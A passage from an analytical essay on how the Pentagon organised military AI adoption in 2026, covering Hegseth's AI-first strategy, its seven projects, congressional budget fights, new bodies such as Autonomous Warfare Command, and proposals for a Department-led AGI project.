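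Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) described the committee as still "nascent" in early March 2026. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had written to Hegseth asking that the committee examine what sabotage of frontier models might look like. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal basis ends in December 2027.

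Two other parts of the act affect how quickly the Pentagon can use new models. One creates a team, led by the CDAO, to write a department-wide framework for testing AI models, with standards for performance and security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The team has until 2028 to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems. The other sets up a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computer systems where staff can experiment safely. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the act also includes security requirements for the AI systems the Pentagon buys.

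### Seven projects with one leader each

Three weeks after the act passed, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His strategy is a six-page memo dated 9 January 2026, published by the Department of War (2026). It was one of three memos that day, alongside others on data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). It sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

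- Swarm Forge runs contests in which companies and elite units try new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, to help commanders plan operations and choose targets.
- Ender's Foundry builds simulations for developing and rehearsing tactics.
- Open Arsenal tries to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
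- Project Grant concerns deterrence, though its one-sentence public description is too vague to show what it will produce.
- GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial models.
- Enterprise Agents develops AI agents for office work.

Each project has what Hegseth called a "single accountable leader", who works with a sponsoring organisation. The leaders must show their progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research. Hegseth wanted the intended users to demonstrate each project within six months, by 9 July 2026. He also gave every service, command and agency 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to run the same way.

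The strategy also requires the CDAO to give Pentagon users access to companies' newest models within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a main criterion when choosing a supplier. That is a demanding target for a department that used to approve software as though it would stay the same for years. The rule is designed for models built by outside companies, since a ministry that trained its own would not need a deadline tied to public release.

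The strategy argues against centralisation. Under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", Hegseth credits small competing teams with America's lead in commercial AI. Officials will decide which tools to keep paying for mainly by measuring their use and impact. Hegseth's strategy depends on continued competition among the leading companies, which Aschenbrenner wanted to merge.

Hegseth also accepted more risk than most of the people who have designed a national project. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not behave as its users intend. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed the opposite priority, with a safety board that could stop a project until its staff had shown that the next step was safe. Hegseth was writing about using models that companies had already released, where a mistake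 would usually do less damage than a mistake in training a new one. But a director who took over an AGI project in the same department would inherit his approach.

### Who can say no

To change what happens when an official refuses a request, Hegseth told Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any rule that is not a law. The board covers data sharing, permission to run software, testing, hiring and contracts. Air University reports that it can take other obstacles to the deputy secretary. Hegseth called it a "SWAT team" in a speech at SpaceX three days after ordering its creation.

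The rule on data is tougher. If an office refuses the CDAO's request for data, it has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who can take the matter to the deputy secretary. Officials who refuse are now recorded by name, as those who broke a rule always were, which partly changes the incentives that Wilson described. Philip Breedlove, a retired Air Force general, made a similar complaint to The Cipher Brief, saying that the people who could delay a purchase "bear zero responsibility for their actions".

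Both measures have limits. The board cannot waive statutory requirements, including those on the colour of money and competition. It meets once a month, so an objection raised the day after a meeting could use up nearly all of the 30 days allowed for a new model. Groves's liaison officer, by contrast, could issue an AAA rating the day a factory needed it. The seven-day rule applies only to data, so a contracting officer who refuses to sign does not have to explain the refusal to Michael.

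### What the leaders control

| | Groves | Portfolio acquisition executive | Leader of a Pace-Setting Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One weapon, which the president wanted | A group of related programmes | One product or contest, set by Hegseth |
| Money | Funds that few in Congress could examine | Budget lines that Congress votes | Shares of other offices' money |
| Contracts | Chose companies himself, usually without competition | Contracting staff in the team | No special power in the strategy |
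| Staff | The Manhattan District and its contractors | Many still belong to other offices | Not assigned in the strategy |
| Answers to | A committee of three | The service's purchasing chief | Michael and the deputy secretary |

The leaders of the Pace-Setting Projects have a clear goal, a deadline and a monthly meeting with people who can overrule others, but they have far less control over money than Groves had. Hegseth named three sources of funding for their work in 2026, and someone else controls each of them. The first is the services' existing AI programmes, which the services run themselves. The second is the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending law of July 2025, in which Congress had already divided the defence money by purpose. The third is the Joint Acceleration Reserve, money that the Pentagon's leaders hold back from the services' budgets.

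If the leader of Agent Network wanted another $50 million for computing power, she could ask the CDAO, which oversees spending on the seven projects, or ask the deputy secretary for a share of the reserve. She might also persuade one of the sponsoring commands to support her. She could not move the money herself, as Groves could. If the deputy secretary agreed, the services would have that much less and would have a reason to argue that the project was not worth it.

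These programmes look more like Project Maven and do not meet the definition of a single-leader programme used here. The resemblance is a reason to expect some of them to work, but it is not evidence that the same arrangement could support a project on Groves's scale.

### Results by December 2026

GenAI.mil has the clearest results. Jake Glassman, a Pentagon technology official, said in January 2026 that more than 800,000 people had used it since its launch the month before, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In September Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said up to 2 million people were using it each week. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports his estimate that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had been using AI before the launch. Two million is about two-thirds of the Pentagon's three million staff and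 troops.

The numbers come from officials responsible for the programme, and they count visitors rather than useful work. They are also weak evidence of the January strategy's effect, because GenAI.mil opened before Hegseth signed it. But even if the true figure is half as large, the Pentagon distributed a commercial product to its staff far faster than usual.

The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the smaller company Reflection to use their technology, including their models, in classified tasks such as planning operations. Anthropic was not among them because of its dispute with the department. The agreements are some evidence that the Pentagon can add suppliers quickly, but officials do not seem to have published how often a new model arrives within 30 days.

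Swarm Forge held a second contest, Crucible 2, in Florida from 22 to 26 June. The CDAO picked 25 companies from a record 133 submissions, according to *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026). Large contractors such as Lockheed Martin took part alongside small robotics firms, and all the companies were to receive contracts for further work. Showing companies' products to soldiers and awarding contracts within days is quick by Pentagon standards, but a better test of the contest will be how many of the products the services later buy in quantity.

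The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the six-month deadline. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the CDAO leads it with three of the military's regional commands. Its agents are supposed to search intelligence and military systems continuously and offer commanders options within seconds, while people make the final decisions on targets. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the network would still undergo testing and evaluation after the launch. Officials have published much less about the other four projects, some of which may be secret.

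### Unused powers, missing staff and conflicting orders

People who knew the Pentagon expected its staff to resist the November overhaul. Blank predicted "six months or a year of chaos and confusion", with some sabotage by officials who had lost authority or staff. General Groen, the former head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought rivalry between and within the services was the biggest danger and told The Cipher Brief, "Tribalism will sink us". Both men spoke within days of Hegseth's announcement, so their forecasts are not evidence that resistance happened.

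In July 2026, both chambers of Congress were working on the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Field found lawmakers worried that the Pentagon had not used the flexible powers they had given it in recent years. The House bill would direct the Pentagon to speed up the commercial purchasing reforms that Congress had ordered only in December 2025. The Senate version would add many new reporting requirements and restrict some officials' travel until they met set objectives.

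The Senate's demands have other motives too. Field describes public arguments between Congress and the Pentagon over the war with Iran and the dismissal of senior officers, and she reads parts of the bills as an attempt to limit the Pentagon's power over policy. The reports would also take up the time of the staff who are meant to speed up procurement. The senators might reply that they need the reports to know whether anyone is using the new powers.

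A contracting officer who has the power to skip a step may choose not to use it because she fears an audit or dislikes the reform. Or she may leave it unused because she is doing the work of three people who left and has had no training in the new method. The Pentagon told its purchasing university to stop teaching the old system and begin teaching the new one, which Blank thought would require training the teachers first. GAO found workforce problems in most of the programmes it examined, which points to the second explanation. Groen also thought too few senior people could work on the overhaul full-time.

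The lack of capacity is better documented than deliberate resistance, and the administration caused part of it by cutting the workforce in the same year that it asked the workforce to change. Stanley mentioned a pilot that uses AI to speed up contracting, which might make up for some of the lost staff. Old habits probably matter too, because people who have prepared files one way for twenty years tend to continue after the rule has gone, but nobody seems to have measured this. GAO's figures for how long major weapon programmes take can't settle the matter, since nearly all those programmes began under the old rules.

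The Barrier Removal Board's records could help separate these causes, because they should show which rule caused each delay, who insisted on it and how long each decision took. Requests that waited in a queue would point to a staff shortage, while refusals by offices with enough people would point to resistance. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the records.

Some delays may come from officials who are obeying the law. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, written by Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, for people who manage AI programmes, compares Hegseth's demand for wartime speed with the binding requirements of the fiscal 2026 act. A manager has to field a new model within 30 days and also satisfy a testing framework that Congress ordered. If she holds the model back for a week to finish a test, her superiors may see the delay as obstruction, but the board has no power to excuse her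 from the test.

### Congress and the money for 2027

The largest delay in late 2026 came from Congress. The administration had asked for about $1.1 trillion in ordinary defence money for financial year 2027 and another $350 billion through reconciliation. The $350 billion included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The House Appropriations Committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated".

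Then the Republicans lost the midterm elections. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress had not passed either part of the budget or finished the defence bill, and that Democrats would control both chambers from January. The risk of a year-long continuing resolution had risen. The Pentagon had its first in financial year 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. If it has another, it will probably have to put off most of its planned AI supercomputers, and no Pentagon board can waive the rule against starting new programmes.

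A new majority could still fund military AI, but Democrats have promised close scrutiny of the Pentagon's contracts and investments since 2025. A director who depended on one-time money and special exemptions would therefore face harder questions in 2027 than in 2026.

### Four new centres of authority

While Congress argued about money, the administration created several bodies that deal with AI or with the weapons that use it.

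| Body | Who leads it | Answers to | What it is meant to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Darío Gil | The energy secretary, with the president's science adviser in general charge | A computing platform and AI models for science |
| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton, with three others | The president and his chief of staff | Coordination, and follow-up on companies' safety promises |
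| Project Meridian | Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich | Hegseth, through Michael | A study of future warfare |
| Project Agincourt | Owen West | Hegseth | A new command for drones and robots |

#### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission comes closest to building models. The order that created it provides for training AI models on the government's scientific data for researchers to use in fields such as energy and biology. Such models are much narrower than the general-purpose ones companies sell; one trained on fusion experiments, for example, would not write software or analyse a captured document.

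Hegseth's strategy commits the Pentagon to support the Genesis platform and use it for its own weapons research. The Pentagon would therefore be a partner in the project, not its owner. Rickover handled a similar split by holding a post on each side, but nobody does that for AI.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, and Michael is one of his three co-leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. All four have other full-time jobs.

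The task force followed an accord that Trump signed with six technology companies in September 2026, in which the companies promised internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews. Trump called the standards "morally binding". Clayton may let the companies set up an organisation to write and police their own safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The task force therefore works on how companies should behave, and its existence makes a government takeover of their laboratories look less likely for now. It might still matter to a future project, because its leaders will learn more about the companies' internal controls than most officials have known.

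#### Project Meridian

Hegseth gave Musk, Luckey and Gingrich 120 days to identify the weapons and technologies American troops will need. Their report is due on 28 January 2027 and will have a public version and a secret annex, according to *Musk, Luckey and Gingrich get 120 days to map America’s future wars* (Stanciuc, 2026). AI is one of the five fields Hegseth listed, along with autonomy, directed energy, robotics and biotechnology.

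Project Meridian has three directors and cannot buy anything itself. Its recommendations could influence what the Pentagon buys, and Musk and Luckey both run companies that sell to the Pentagon, which is one reason the lawsuit over the panel's secrecy matters. The panel's report is due three days before the AGI steering committee's, so Hegseth could soon have two sets of advice on advanced technology, one from thirteen or more officials and one from two entrepreneurs and a former politician.

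#### Autonomous Warfare Command

Project Agincourt has the strongest single leader of the four. West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit to design Autonomous Warfare Command, the drone and robot command that Hegseth announced in September. He and his deputy, Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

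West has one goal and one superior, and the command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) notes that the command would be the first new one since Space Command in 2019.

Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reports that the command would also have "service-like authorities". The usual example of a command with such authorities is Special Operations Command, which Congress gave its own budget line and purchasing powers in the late 1980s. It can buy what its troops need, while most commands have to ask a service for equipment and wait for the service to buy it. A commander of drone forces with the same powers would be more like Groves than anyone in the January strategy.

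Congress has to approve a new command of this kind, and West and Strasiser planned to discuss the purchasing powers with lawmakers by the end of December. If no law follows, they wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation would let the work start, but Hegseth can delegate only the powers he already has, and a later secretary could revoke the delegation with another memo.

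Each service will keep a share of the work by setting up its own part of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Other joint commands have similar parts, so this alone is not a sign of resistance. Funding may cause more trouble. The Pentagon asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them in 2027, most of it through reconciliation, while the Senate committee's bill lists $6.2 billion. The bill may include other drone spending elsewhere, but the gap is still very large. The services had also probably finished most of their 2028 plans before Hegseth announced the command, so its first full budget would have to come out of theirs.

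### Where that leaves frontier models

None of the four bodies trains frontier models. The Pentagon's own AI offices buy them, and Congress has not yet acted on the Pentagon's plan for government-owned supercomputers.

Authority over AI inside the Pentagon has nevertheless become concentrated in Michael, who has more of it than any head of the CDAO had. He supervises the CDAO, sees the monthly reports on the seven projects, runs the Barrier Removal Board, rules on refusals to share data, commissions Project Meridian and helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force. But he does not control the services' budgets or contracts, and West's project bypasses him and reports to Hegseth. These six duties would also leave him little time to run a laboratory.

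In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed that the Pentagon study the idea. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the CDAO "assess the value of creating a centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI. The study would cover the project's chain of command, size, location, staff, security against Chinese spies and effect on relations with other countries. The CDAO would also have to define several levels of AGI, which would give a project manager more precise goals than the commission's definition does.

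The amendment would require only an assessment, not the construction of anything. It would also require a report on the CDAO's shortcomings, including its organisation and the qualifications of its staff. The office would thus be judging whether the Pentagon needs a much larger AI project while under scrutiny from Congress, and it might expect that project either to expand its role or to replace it.
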